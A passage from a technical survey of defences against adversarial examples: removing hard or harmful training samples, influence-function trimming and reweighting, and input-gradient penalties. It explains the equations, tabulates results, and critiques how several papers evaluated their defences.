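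The abstract reports detection accuracy between 94.67% and 99.89%, but the two figures measure different things. The lower is the share of Carlini–Wagner examples that the detector caught on SVHN, where it also rejected 6% of normal images. The higher is the share of five-step attack examples on MNIST that either the detector caught or the culled network classified correctly. The detector alone caught only 33.80% of those examples. With 15 steps, it caught 96.31%, but the culled network classified only 1.71% of the remainder correctly.

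Liu and colleagues assumed that the attacker had both networks but did not know that the defender was comparing them. An attacker who did know could use the gradients of both networks to find a change to the input that gives them the same wrong answer. Liu and colleagues left testing this attack to future work.

In the January 2018 abstract of their paper, Liu and colleagues claimed that deleting outliers "makes the model more robust". In the December abstract, they instead presented a detection framework based on the difference in robustness between the networks.

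### EasyCore

*The Easy Path to Robustness* (Ramesh, Roy and colleagues, 2025) introduces EasyCore, a method that chooses samples by how sensitive the loss is to changes in the image.

1. Train a network on the full dataset in the ordinary way and save a copy after every epoch.
2. For each saved copy and each training image, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and take its Euclidean length.
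3. Average these lengths over all the copies.
4. Sort the images from the lowest average to the highest.
5. Keep a chosen fraction from the low end and train a new network on it.

The score in step 3 is the average input gradient norm:

$$\mathrm{AIGN}(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\| \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(F_{\theta_i}(x), y) \big\|_2,$$

where $\theta_i$ are the weights after epoch $i$ and $N$ is the number of epochs. Suppose the gradient lengths for one image are 2.0, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 over four epochs, and for another 2.0, 1.8, 1.5 and 1.1. Their scores are 0.65 and 1.6. The network learned the first image quickly, so it counts as easy, while the second stayed hard throughout. The scores from two different architectures were similar, so a defender can compute them once for a dataset and reuse them.

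Attackers follow the same gradient, so the score might predict vulnerability. In tests on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell steadily from the easiest images to the hardest. Ramesh and colleagues also trained a network on 1,200 points in a plane and then on only the easiest 720, and the smaller set gave a visibly simpler boundary. However, deleting images with large gradients does not limit the gradients of the network trained on the remaining images. Other defences penalise a network's gradients directly during training.

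The table gives the results for ordinary training on CIFAR-10, without any adversarial training.

| Share of training set kept | Random subset: clean | Random subset: robust | Easiest images: clean | Easiest images: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58.73% | 44.63% | 57.95% | 46.66% |
| 20% | 84.56% | 54.53% | 77.40% | 51.71% |
| 40% | 91.42% | 49.82% | 85.02% | 52.12% |
| 60% | 93.30% | 49.51% | 89.57% | 56.11% |

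At 60%, EasyCore had 6.6 points higher robust accuracy than a random subset and 3.7 points lower clean accuracy. At 20%, both accuracies were lower than with a random subset. The case for EasyCore is stronger on CIFAR-100. The easiest 60% gave 31.88% robust accuracy, compared with 24.45% for a random subset, while clean accuracy fell only from 73.76% to 72.01%. No random subset of any size exceeded 29.33% robust accuracy.

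The random subsets make the CIFAR-10 result harder to interpret. Training on a random 20% of the images gave higher robust accuracy than training on a random 60%, so using less data can itself improve robustness on this test. The easiest 40% and the random 20% gave nearly the same clean accuracy, but the random subset's robust accuracy was 2.4 points higher with half as many images. The comparison also omits the full dataset, so it does not show whether EasyCore is better than training on all the images.

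The larger problem is the perturbation budget of 8/2550, which is a tenth of the usual one and less than one step on the 256-level pixel scale. An attacker who had to save the image as an ordinary 8-bit file could not make a change that small. Even so, the attack fooled the best CIFAR-10 network on more than a third of the images it had classified correctly. On ImageNet the budget was smaller, at 4/2550, and the network trained on the easiest 40% of images reached only 19.46%, against 16.11% for one trained on a random subset.

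### Removal combined with adversarial training

Ramesh and colleagues did test EasyCore at 8/255, but with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that fits clean images and penalises differences between the network's outputs for clean and attacked versions. Under 20-step PGD, training on the easiest 60% of CIFAR-10 gave 48.01% robust accuracy, compared with 46.27% for a random 60%. The easy subset also gave slightly better clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the robust accuracies were 25.53% and 22.40%. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, attacked at 4/255, EasyCore did better than random selection with smaller subsets but worse with a 40% subset, where it gave 51.66% and random selection gave 52.76%.

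On CIFAR-10, EasyCore's robust accuracy rose with every increase in data, from 28.41% with 5% of the images to 48.01% with 60%. Li and colleagues trained the same architecture with TRADES on the full dataset and measured 51.83% under a stronger version of PGD, with 50 steps and ten restarts. The training settings differed, but on this evidence EasyCore chooses a better subset than random selection does, and training on the full dataset is better still.

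Deleting fewer samples might avoid this loss. In *A Data-Centric Approach for Improving Adversarial Training*, Azizmalayeri, Zarei and colleagues (2023) divided the training set into four parts and scored each part with a network trained on the other three. They deleted the images whose correct labels got the lowest probabilities, then adversarially trained a new network on the rest. Deleting 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images raised robust accuracy from 48.42% to 49.74% without reducing clean accuracy.

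The gain is fragile. Deleting 200 images lowered robust accuracy to 47.06%, and using a different hardness score lowered it to 43.94%. The standard deviation across repeated runs without deletion was 0.54 points, so the 1.3-point gain is larger than typical noise, but it is also the best result from six settings. On SVHN, Azizmalayeri and colleagues report an increase from 83.21% to 88.51%. Those figures look much too high for a budget of 8/255.

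Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, used a larger network but measured only 52.88% accuracy for ordinary adversarial training on SVHN under PGD, and 35.20% under a stronger attack.

Their own experiments give the best evidence that removal can help. They ranked the CIFAR-10 images by how often a network misclassified them during training, deleted the 10,000 hardest, and trained adversarially on the other 40,000. Robust accuracy rose from 51.80% to 53.36%, while clean accuracy fell from 87.19% to 84.70%. When they deleted the 10,000 easiest images instead, robust accuracy fell to 49.71% and clean accuracy hardly changed.

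Lee and colleagues also removed the hardest 10% of training samples at three budgets, using the same budget for training and testing. They evaluated the networks with A³, an automated attack that adapts its random starting points.

| Budget | Full training set | Without the hardest 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 51.80% | 52.56% |
| 4/255 | 71.96% | 72.64% |
| 2/255 | 83.04% | 82.70% |

The gain was less than one percentage point at the two larger budgets and became a small loss at 2/255. Under ordinary PGD, deleting images slightly lowered robust accuracy even at 8/255, from 56.44% to 56.18%. In a separate experiment that varied the share of images deleted, the benefit was again smaller at smaller budgets. Lee and colleagues conclude that the improvement is a characteristic of adversarial training.

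The benefit of deleting hard samples may also depend on having little data. In *PUMA*, Maroto and Frossard (2024) added a million generated images to CIFAR-10 before adversarial training. Deleting the hardest 12% then barely changed robust accuracy, from 58.57% to 58.40%, and lowered clean accuracy from 87.87% to 86.05%. Deletion helped early in training, but the advantage disappeared as the network saw more new images. Deletion therefore seems unlikely to improve the leading network on RobustBench, which trained on far more synthetic images.

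### Why removal depends on adversarial training

A simple classifier shows why hard samples do more harm in adversarial training. Suppose it converts its score $m$ for the correct class into a probability $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. A sample's influence on the next weight update is roughly proportional to $1-\sigma(m)$, which is 0.002 for an easy sample with $m = 6$ and 0.27 for a hard one with $m = 1$. If an attack lowers both scores by 1, these values rise to 0.007 and 0.50. The easy sample still has almost no influence, while the hard one has nearly twice as much as before. Lee and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear classifier and show that the gap grows with the perturbation budget.

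They also trained networks on only the 10,000 hardest images. Ordinary training reached 77.60% clean accuracy, almost the same as the 78.46% from the 10,000 easiest. Adversarial training reached 61.63% clean accuracy and 39.56% robust accuracy when trained on the easiest images, but only 19.92% and 8.68% when trained on the hardest. That robust accuracy of 8.68% is worse than guessing among ten classes. Hard images evidently contain many features that are useful to an ordinary network, but very few that remain useful under attack.

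Lee and colleagues explain this with a simplified model. In this model, a normal image has one robust feature and many fragile ones, and the attacker can reverse only the fragile ones. A hard image has fragile features and one that the network can memorise, but no robust feature. Adversarial training gives the fragile features no weight and divides the weight between the robust feature and the memorised one in proportion to the numbers of normal and hard images. With 40,000 normal images and 10,000 hard ones, the memorised feature gets a quarter as much weight as the robust one. That weight doesn't help the network classify a new normal image, and deleting the hard images removes it.

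The model assumes that hard images have no robust feature, so it cannot be used to prove this. But it does explain why deletion alone would leave most of the problem in place. Normal images also have fragile features, and ordinary training uses them because they help predict the label. The network can still learn these features from the remaining images, however carefully the defender chooses which ones to delete.

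The "robust dataset" of Ilyas and colleagues fits this account, since they made it by modifying images rather than selecting them. None of the removal experiments above tested an ordinarily trained network at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Such a network would probably have robust accuracy close to zero, like the standard network on RobustBench, since EasyCore's best network already failed so often at a tenth of that perturbation budget. The available results therefore support removing training images only as an addition to adversarial training, where it adds one or two points at best on CIFAR-10.

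### Typical and rare inputs

Deleting hard samples usually makes a network worse at recognising unusual inputs. Ramesh and colleagues found that EasyCore's advantage was clearest on easy images, in both the training and test sets. The method is designed to do this, but the difference between easy and hard images matters if an attacker can choose which image to start from. For example, an attacker who needs any picture of a dog to be classified as a cat can pick an unusual dog.

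Keeping the hard samples may not protect such inputs either. Lee and colleagues adversarially trained one network with the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images and another without them, then attacked both networks on those images. The network trained with them reached up to 100% robust accuracy, and the other had 0%. With the 5,000 easiest images, a network that had never seen them still classified a good share correctly under attack. The network trained with the hard images had apparently memorised them, which would not help it with new ones. When the researchers gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels, robust accuracy on the test set barely changed, but clean accuracy fell. Deleting hard samples therefore probably lowers clean accuracy more than robust accuracy.

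Heavy culling can greatly reduce clean accuracy. On SVHN, Liu and colleagues report 94.26% clean accuracy with all 40,556 training images, 89.41% with 28,420 and 58.14% with 4,081. Some of this drop comes from having less training data, regardless of which images are removed. Culling also changes the balance between classes. On MNIST, stricter thresholds increased the share of zeros and sixes and reduced the share of ones and nines. Ramesh and colleagues had the same problem on ImageNet, where some classes are harder than others, and had to select images class by class.

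Both difficulties are reasons to keep the hard samples and reduce their effect. Label smoothing trains the network towards, say, 90% "cat", with the remaining 10% spread over the other classes, which discourages it from memorising the label. Lee and colleagues smooth the labels of hard images more than those of easy ones. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this gave 54.03% robust accuracy and 87.13% clean accuracy, compared with 52.56% and 86.44% for deleting the hardest 10%. Smoothing also removes the need to choose how many images to delete. Robust accuracy peaked when they deleted about 20% of CIFAR-10, but the best amount changed with the budget.

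Maroto and Frossard delete the easiest images instead, and weaken the training attack on the images closest to the decision boundary. With a million generated images, this raised clean accuracy from 87.87% to 91.37% and left robust accuracy almost unchanged at 58.53%. Deleting the easiest 22% without weakening the attack lowered robust accuracy to 57.40%.

Data selection may matter more for other kinds of attack. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks' success rate fell by about 3.2% on average with ten times more data, and by about 13.4% with a model ten times larger. Some models trained on carefully selected images, such as DINOv2, did better than others trained on far more images that were less carefully selected. But these models also differed in architecture and training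 method. None of the attacks used the model's gradient; they were random noise, masks, altered objects, image corruptions and changes of style.

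## Removing samples by their estimated influence on adversarial error

Deleting hard samples assumes that difficult images are the ones that make a network vulnerable. Influence functions let the defender estimate the harm directly, by estimating how much the model's loss on attacked inputs would change if a given sample had not been in the training set. The defender then deletes the samples that seem to do the most harm. Measuring this change exactly would require retraining the model without each sample in turn, which would take 50,000 training runs for CIFAR-10.

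The defender has to generate adversarial examples to make these estimates, but only from a separate validation set, and the model never trains on them. The method is therefore a borderline case among alternatives to adversarial training.

### Deriving the estimate

Let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the loss of a model with weights $\theta$ on a labelled sample $z$, and let $\hat\theta$ be the weights that minimise the total loss over the training samples $z_i$. At the minimum, the samples' gradients sum to zero:

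$$\sum_i \nabla \ell(z_i;\hat\theta) = 0.$$

Now reduce the weight of one sample, $z_j$, in the total from 1 to $1-t$. The minimum moves to new weights $\theta_t$, which satisfy

$$\sum_i \nabla \ell(z_i;\theta_t) - t\,\nabla \ell(z_j;\theta_t) = 0.$$

Differentiating this with respect to $t$ at $t=0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta_t}{dt} = \nabla \ell(z_j;\hat\theta), \qquad H = \sum_i \nabla^2 \ell(z_i;\hat\theta).$$

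The Hessian $H$ contains the second derivatives of the total loss and describes how sharply it curves in each direction. Where the curvature is steep, removing one sample moves the weights only slightly, because a larger move would sharply raise the loss on the other samples. Deleting the sample corresponds to $t=1$, so the defender extrapolates linearly from $t=0$ and estimates that the weights change by about $H^{-1}\nabla \ell(z_j;\hat\theta)$.

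The last step converts this into a change in adversarial error. The defender attacks every validation input $x$ to get a set $V'$ of adversarial examples $x'$ with their original labels $y$. The influence of sample $j$ is the gradient of the loss on that set, multiplied by the change in the weights:

$$I_j = \Big(\sum_{(x',y)\in V'} \nabla \ell(x',y;\hat\theta)\Big)^{\!\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z_j;\hat\theta).$$

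If $I_j$ is negative, deleting the sample should lower the loss on the attacked inputs.

A model that predicts a single number illustrates the error in the straight-line step. Suppose the loss on each training value $z$ is $\tfrac12(\theta - z)^2$ and the values are 1, 2, 3 and 10. The best $\theta$ is their mean, 4, and $H$ is 4. The gradient for the value 10 is $4-10=-6$, so the formula estimates that deleting it will move $\theta$ by $-6/4$, to 2.5. The correct new $\theta$ is the mean of the other three values, 2. With thousands of samples, deleting one moves the weights much less and the estimate is much closer.

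Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2024), in *What Data Benefits My Classifier?*, checked the estimates on a toy dataset of 150 training samples by leaving out each of 125 samples in turn and retraining. The rank correlation between the estimated and actual effects was 0.99. But this tests only single deletions, and the effects of several deletions don't simply add up. If two harmful samples are nearly identical, deleting either one changes little because the other remains, so both may look harmless.

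The derivation also assumes that training has reached the minimum of a strictly convex loss, which curves upwards in every direction and has only one minimum. Logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns its score into a probability, can meet this condition. The loss of a deep network isn't strictly convex, and its Hessian may have no inverse.

Chhabra and colleagues work around this by running each input through the trained network and taking its embedding (the numbers an inner layer outputs). They fit a linear classifier to the embeddings and compute the influences for that classifier. This makes the calculation valid, but the attack now changes the embedding instead of the image. A change of 8/255 per pixel might move an embedding a long way or hardly at all, so robustness to changes in the embedding doesn't establish robustness to changes in the image.

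### The trimming algorithm

Chhabra and colleagues use the scores to trim the training set.

1. Train the model and attack the validation set.
2. Compute $I_j$ for every training sample.
3. Sort the samples from the most negative score to the most positive.
4. Delete samples from the negative end, up to a chosen number, stopping early if no negative scores remain.
5. Retrain on the rest.

The toy dataset has two clouds of points in a plane, with 150 points for training and 100 for validation. Deleting ten training points raised accuracy on the attacked validation points from 0.01 to 0.42. The ten points were chosen using the same validation set, which favours the method.

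Chhabra and colleagues then used four real datasets with separate test sets. The models predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 (Adult), whether a customer will take out a term deposit (Bank), whether a celebrity in a photograph is smiling (CelebA), and whether an online comment is toxic (Jigsaw Toxicity). Deleting up to 5% of the training data by estimated influence raised accuracy on attacked test inputs for all four datasets, while deleting the same number of samples at random did not help. The results were similar for a small neural network with two hidden layers.

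So the scores carry information that random selection lacks. But the attacks altered the classifiers' inputs, which were 39 features per face for CelebA and text embeddings for Jigsaw, rather than pixels or words. An attacker who has to write a real comment might find no wording that produces the altered embedding.

### An attack that flips every prediction

A linear classifier computes a score $f(x)=\theta\cdot x+b$ and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Chhabra and colleagues' attack moves the input straight towards the decision boundary and a little beyond it:

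$$x' = x - \gamma\,\frac{f(x)}{\|\theta\|^2}\,\theta, \qquad \gamma > 1.$$

Substituting $x'$ into the score gives

$$f(x') = \theta\cdot x + b - \gamma\,f(x)\,\frac{\theta\cdot\theta}{\|\theta\|^2} = (1-\gamma)\,f(x).$$

Since $\gamma$ is greater than 1, the new score has the opposite sign to the old one. The attack has no perturbation budget, so it moves each input as far as needed to flip the prediction. This holds for every linear classifier, regardless of its training data.

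The attack makes correct predictions wrong and wrong ones correct, so accuracy on attacked inputs is exactly 1 minus clean accuracy. The toy model's accuracy of 0.01 under attack therefore implies a clean accuracy of 0.99. If Chhabra and colleagues had attacked the trimmed model afresh, a result of 0.42 would mean that clean accuracy had fallen from 0.99 to 0.58. They appear instead to have tested the trimmed model on adversarial examples made for the original one. They describe the attacked points as crowding around the original decision boundary.

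A one-feature example shows how accuracy on the old adversarial examples can rise. Let the original score be $f(x)=x$, which puts the boundary at 0, and let $\gamma$ be 1.1. The attack moves a positive sample from 2 to −0.2 and a negative sample from −2 to 0.2, and the model misclassifies both. Suppose that trimming and retraining shift the boundary to −0.3. The model now classifies the point at −0.2 correctly but still misclassifies the one at 0.2, so its accuracy on the old adversarial examples rises from 0% to 50%.

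An attacker who repeats the calculation against the new model gets a score of 2.3 for the positive sample and moves it to −0.53, again on the wrong side of the boundary. The shift also reduces the negative sample's distance from the boundary from 2 to 1.7, which makes that sample easier to attack.

A shift of this kind can fix errors in only one of the two classes, since the other class's adversarial examples end up further on the wrong side. If the classes are about the same size, accuracy on the old examples can't rise much above one half. The toy result of 0.42 would fit this explanation.

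### What "adaptive" means in the evasion experiment

Chhabra and colleagues also present trimming as a defence against an adaptive adversary. This adversary is adaptive in a weaker sense than usual, since it adapts only by choosing a random 5% to 25% of the test inputs to perturb. The defender does not know which inputs were perturbed, but responds after the attack by deleting 2.5% of the training set and retraining.

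Chhabra and colleagues repeated this ten times on each of the four datasets and report that accuracy after trimming rose well above its level before the attack. Their appendix gives settings for several other experiments but not this one. They do not say whether they recomputed the attack after retraining, though the order of events suggests that they didn't.

Yang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions*, ran nearly the same experiment and published enough figures to settle the question for their own results. They replace $H^{-1}$ in the influence formula with the identity matrix, so the score is the inner product of the sample's gradient and the gradient of the loss on attacked inputs. This avoids the computation needed to estimate the Hessian and still gives a score when the Hessian has no inverse. To make the scores more stable, they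 average them over five versions of the trained model, each with a few weights randomly dropped.

They used logistic regression on three of the same datasets. They tried deleting harmful samples, giving them the opposite label, and reweighting all samples by their influence. The table shows the averages over ten attacks. The last two rows follow from the sign-flip formula.

| | Bank | CelebA | Jigsaw Toxicity |
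|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | 80.31% | 85.26% | 73.58% |
| After the attack, no defence | 70.79% | 75.33% | 66.18% |
| After relabelling harmful samples | 87.45% | 77.30% | 70.51% |
| After reweighting | 86.44% | 75.10% | 70.67% |
| Share of inputs attacked, implied by the first two rows | 15.7% | 14.1% | 15.7% |
| Best possible accuracy if the attack were recomputed | 84.3% | 85.9% | 84.3% |

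If a model is right on 80.31% of inputs and the attack flips a share $p$ of its predictions, accuracy falls by $p(0.8031-0.1969)$. Accuracy on Bank fell by 9.52 points, which implies a $p$ of 15.7%. The shares for all three datasets are close to 15%, the midpoint of the range the attacker chose from, so the attack evidently flipped every prediction it targeted.

An attack recomputed against the defended model would flip the same share of predictions again. Even a classifier that made no mistakes on clean inputs would then score only 84.3% on Bank. Yang and colleagues report 87.45%, so they must have tested the defended model on examples made for the undefended one.

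Much of the gain on Bank is also unrelated to the attack. Even if the relabelled model had classified every old adversarial example correctly, it would have needed about 85% accuracy on the untouched inputs to reach 87.45%, compared with the original model's 80.31%. Chhabra and colleagues likewise found that trimming the training data to improve clean accuracy raised it by 10% on Bank but hardly at all on the other datasets. The original Bank model was apparently a poor fit, and changing its training data improved it in general.

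On CelebA, where the original model was better, the defences barely worked even against old examples. Relabelling recovered 2 of the 10 points lost to the attack, and reweighting recovered none. When influence was estimated with LiSSA, relabelling reduced accuracy on CelebA to 68.68%, compared with 75.33% without any defence, even though LiSSA approximates the inverse Hessian and should suit a convex model like this one.

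### Reweighting samples instead of deleting them

Deletion treats a slightly harmful sample the same as a very harmful one. In *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning*, Qiao, Ding and colleagues (2025) instead adjust the weight of every sample. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain samples had not been in its training data, usually without retraining it from scratch.

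Let $u_i$ be the change in sample $i$'s weight, so that −1 deletes the sample and 0 leaves it alone. Let $I_i$ be its influence on the loss over attacked inputs, as before, and $C_i$ its influence on the loss over clean ones. Qiao and colleagues choose the weights by solving

$$\min_u \; -\sum_i u_i I_i + \lambda \sum_i u_i^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i u_i I_i \le \Delta, \;\; \sum_i u_i C_i \ge 0.$$

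The first term rewards an estimated fall in the attacked loss, and the second, scaled by $\lambda$, keeps the changes small. The limit $\Delta$, set from the model's current robustness, prevents overcorrection. The last constraint rules out any set of weights expected to increase the loss on clean inputs.

If neither constraint is binding, the solution is $u_i = I_i/(2\lambda)$, which lowers the weight of harmful samples and raises that of helpful ones in proportion to their influence. If these weights would harm clean accuracy, the solution removes the part that causes the harm. The defender can then update the model in one step using the inverse Hessian, or use the weights in another unlearning algorithm.

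Qiao and colleagues compared deletion and reweighting in a range of unlearning algorithms, on the four datasets that Chhabra and colleagues used. Reweighting gave higher accuracy on attacked inputs than deletion on every dataset, for both logistic regression and a small neural network. On CIFAR-100, where they updated only the last layer of a 50-layer network, reweighting did at least as well as deletion. The benefit from deletion levelled off once they had removed between 5% and 20% of the samples, while accuracy on clean inputs kept falling.

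In some cases, reweighting improved accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs. Qiao and colleagues call this a "free lunch", and it was most pronounced with small training sets, including logistic regression trained on 1,000 samples from Adult or Bank. But Qiao and colleagues use the same attack formula as Chhabra and colleagues. If they had recomputed the attack against the updated model, the two accuracies would have added up to 100%, so they could not both have risen. For logistic regression, at least, the improvement on attacked inputs must have been measured on examples made for the old model.

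They also found that about three quarters of the training samples in Adult made the model more vulnerable by this measure, meaning that removing any one of them lowered the loss on attacked inputs. The likely reason is that attacked inputs keep their original labels but lie on the wrong side of the boundary, so they act like mislabelled data. An ordinary, correctly labelled sample pulls the boundary away from where it would need to be to fit the attacked inputs, so it can be scored as harmful even if nothing is wrong with it. Deleting the samples with the most negative scores may therefore remove some of those that do most to hold the original boundary in place.

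### Retraining without removing anything

If a defence works only by moving the boundary away from old adversarial examples, other ways of moving it should also work. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) tested one such way on models that detect malicious network traffic. They retrained the models daily on a random sample of all the traffic collected so far, without using adversarial examples or selecting samples by influence.

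The attacker knew the model completely on the first day and used its gradients to perturb the whole test set. elShehaby and Matrawy then measured accuracy when the gradients were from the same day, one retraining old, or two retrainings old. They tested a linear support vector machine (SVM), a small fully connected network and a convolutional network.

| Model and attack | Before the attack | Current gradients | One day old | Two days old |
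|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, FGSM | 99.8% | 15.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Fully connected network, FGSM | 99.7% | 75.6% | 93.8% | 96.6% |
| Fully connected network, PGD | 99.7% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| Convolutional network, FGSM | 99.7% | 84.2% | 95.7% | 98.9% |
| Convolutional network, PGD | 99.7% | 58.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |

One ordinary retraining undid most of the damage, and all of it for the SVM. The SVM result is surprising and needs replicating, because two linear models trained on overlapping data usually have similar weights, and a perturbation that fools one often fools the other. The neural networks recovered less completely. One day after the FGSM attack, the fully connected network still missed 12% of the malicious traffic, compared with almost none before the attack.

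Retraining a strictly convex model on unchanged data gives exactly the same weights, so retraining alone would not explain the results of Chhabra and colleagues. The intrusion detectors changed because new traffic arrived each day. Influence-based trimming can be seen as an efficient way to get a similar change from a fixed dataset, since it finds the few deletions that move the boundary furthest from the old adversarial examples. This would explain why random deletion had so little effect.

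Moving the boundary has some practical value if attackers are slow. elShehaby and Matrawy argue that an attack on a network takes time to prepare, because the attacker has to turn changes in the model's input features into changes in real traffic that remains malicious. By then, the gradients the attacker used may be out of date.

They also describe the limits of this protection. Some adversarial examples keep working after an update, and some inputs that used to be safe may become vulnerable. Random perturbations should work as well as before, since they don't depend on gradients. An attacker with up-to-date training data could train a substitute model each time the defender retrains. In their tests, the daily updates gave no protection against attacks that used current gradients, which a white-box attacker has by definition.

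### Measuring real progress

For a linear classifier, the shortest change that reaches the decision boundary has $L_2$ length

$$d(x) = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|\theta\|}.$$

To make the classifier more robust, a training set has to increase the distance between correctly classified test inputs and the decision boundary. The robust accuracy at an $L_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$ is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that lie more than $\varepsilon$ from the boundary. The defender can compute this share without running an attack, and it is also a certified accuracy. For an $L_\infty$ budget, the sum of the absolute weights replaces $\|\theta\|$ in the distance formula. Multiplying all the weights and $b$ by 100 doesn't change the distance, so making the model more confident in this way doesn't improve its robust accuracy.

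In the one-feature example, trimming moved the boundary from 0 to −0.3. The positive sample's distance to the boundary rose from 2 to 2.3 and the negative sample's fell from 2 to 1.7, so the average stayed at 2. Chhabra, Yang and Qiao and their colleagues report accuracy on perturbed inputs but not distance to the boundary, which one line of code could compute for the logistic regression models all three groups used.

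The sign-flip attack is also poorly suited to choosing which samples to remove. When the attacker recomputes the attack, every attacked input has the score $(1-\gamma)f(x)$. The only way to reduce the loss on correctly classified inputs is then to shrink their original scores, which makes the model less confident in its correct answers but no harder to fool.

A fixed budget avoids this problem. With labels $y=\pm1$, the worst $L_2$ perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ gives

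$$x' = x - \varepsilon\, y\,\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}, \qquad y f(x') = y f(x) - \varepsilon\|\theta\|.$$

If the weights change slightly, the attacker can recompute $x'$ or keep the old one. In both cases the gradient of the margin $y f(x')$ with respect to $\theta$ is the same:

$$y\,x - \varepsilon\,\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

Influence scores computed on fixed-budget adversarial examples would therefore predict how a deletion affects a recomputed attack, at least when the weights change little. Chhabra and colleagues mention that their method can use FGSM or PGD, which both have a fixed budget, but they give no results for either. A fair test would delete samples according to these scores, retrain, and compare the distances $d(x)$ with those obtained after deleting the same number of samples at random.

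## Penalising the gradient and curvature of the loss

A defender can also keep the training data unchanged and change the training loss. Gradient-based attacks succeed because small changes to the pixels can raise the loss sharply, so the simplest penalty adds the size of the input gradient to the loss. EasyCore chooses training images by the length of this gradient, whereas a penalty reduces the gradient directly.

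### Deriving the penalty

Close to an image $x$, the loss is roughly linear. With $g = \nabla_x \mathcal{L}$,

$$\mathcal{L}(x+\delta) \approx \mathcal{L}(x) + g\cdot\delta.$$

Under an $L_\infty$ budget, the best attack on a linear loss is the FGSM step. Each pixel value then adds $\varepsilon |g_i|$ to the loss, which gives a total rise of

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big[\mathcal{L}(x+\delta) - \mathcal{L}(x)\big] \approx \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1.$$

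If the absolute values of the entries in the gradient $g$ add up to 20 and $\varepsilon$ is 8/255, the loss rises by about 0.63. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability, so this rise would reduce a probability of 0.90 to 0.48. For an $L_2$ budget, the Euclidean length of $g$ replaces the sum, as Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) show in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*.

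The defender adds this term to the training objective, with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathcal{L}(F_\theta(x),y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(F_\theta(x),y)\|_1\big].$$

For each batch, the program backpropagates once to get the loss gradient with respect to the pixels, computes the penalty and adds it to the loss. It then differentiates the total with respect to the weights. This second backward pass runs through the first, so it needs second derivatives, which measure how each pixel's gradient would change if a weight changed. Drucker and LeCun introduced the technique in the early 1990s as double backpropagation, to improve accuracy on new data rather than to resist attacks.

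### A small gradient is not enough

The penalty measures the slope only at the training image. Suppose a two-class linear classifier has margin $m = y\,(w\cdot x)$ and loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$. The absolute values of its input gradient sum to $(1-\sigma(m))\sum_i|w_i|$. With $m = 0.5$ and $\sum_i|w_i| = 20$, this sum is about 7.6. An attack at 8/255 lowers the margin by 0.63, to −0.13, and changes the prediction.

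Multiplying every weight by 20 raises the margin to 10 and reduces the gradient sum to 0.018, so the first-order formula predicts that an attack will raise the loss by only 0.0006. The attack actually lowers the margin by 12.5, to −2.5, so the predicted class still changes and the loss rises to 2.6. Scaling the weights has reduced the penalty by a factor of about 400 without moving the decision boundary.

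Defensive distillation hid gradients in much the same way. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues warn in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) that small gradients can give a false sense of robustness. Rescaling would increase the penalty on training images that the network misclassifies or that lie very near the boundary, but a large network can fit almost all its training images with a wide margin.

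Gradients that are small on training images may not be small on test images. In experiments on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that as training continued, gradient norms fell on the training set but rose on the test set.

### Equivalence with one-step adversarial training

An early form of adversarial training minimised the average of the loss on a clean image and the loss after an FGSM step. To first order, this average is

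$$\tfrac12\big[\mathcal{L}(x) + \mathcal{L}(x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g))\big] \approx \mathcal{L}(x) + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\|g\|_1,$$

which is the gradient penalty with $\lambda = \varepsilon/2$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the equivalence on CIFAR-10 with small convolutional networks. Gradient penalties, one-step adversarial training and seven-step PGD training all gave similar trade-offs between accuracy and vulnerability. However, the test attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255, which leaves the loss little room to curve.

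The equivalence fails at larger budgets. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of PGD steps and attacked them at 8/255, targeting each wrong class in turn. Networks trained with one or two steps had about 84% clean accuracy but 0.0% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy was 45.91% with four steps and 46.14% with sixteen.

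One-step training only requires a low loss at the point where the step lands. A network can meet this requirement with a loss surface that dips at that point but stays high elsewhere in the budget. A gradient penalty has no landing point, so a network cannot exploit it in this way. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) compared the two methods on ImageNet at 4/255. The FGSM-trained network eventually collapsed, with 52% accuracy under FGSM but 9.78% under 100-step PGD. The network trained with a gradient penalty did not collapse.

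### Early gradient and Jacobian penalties

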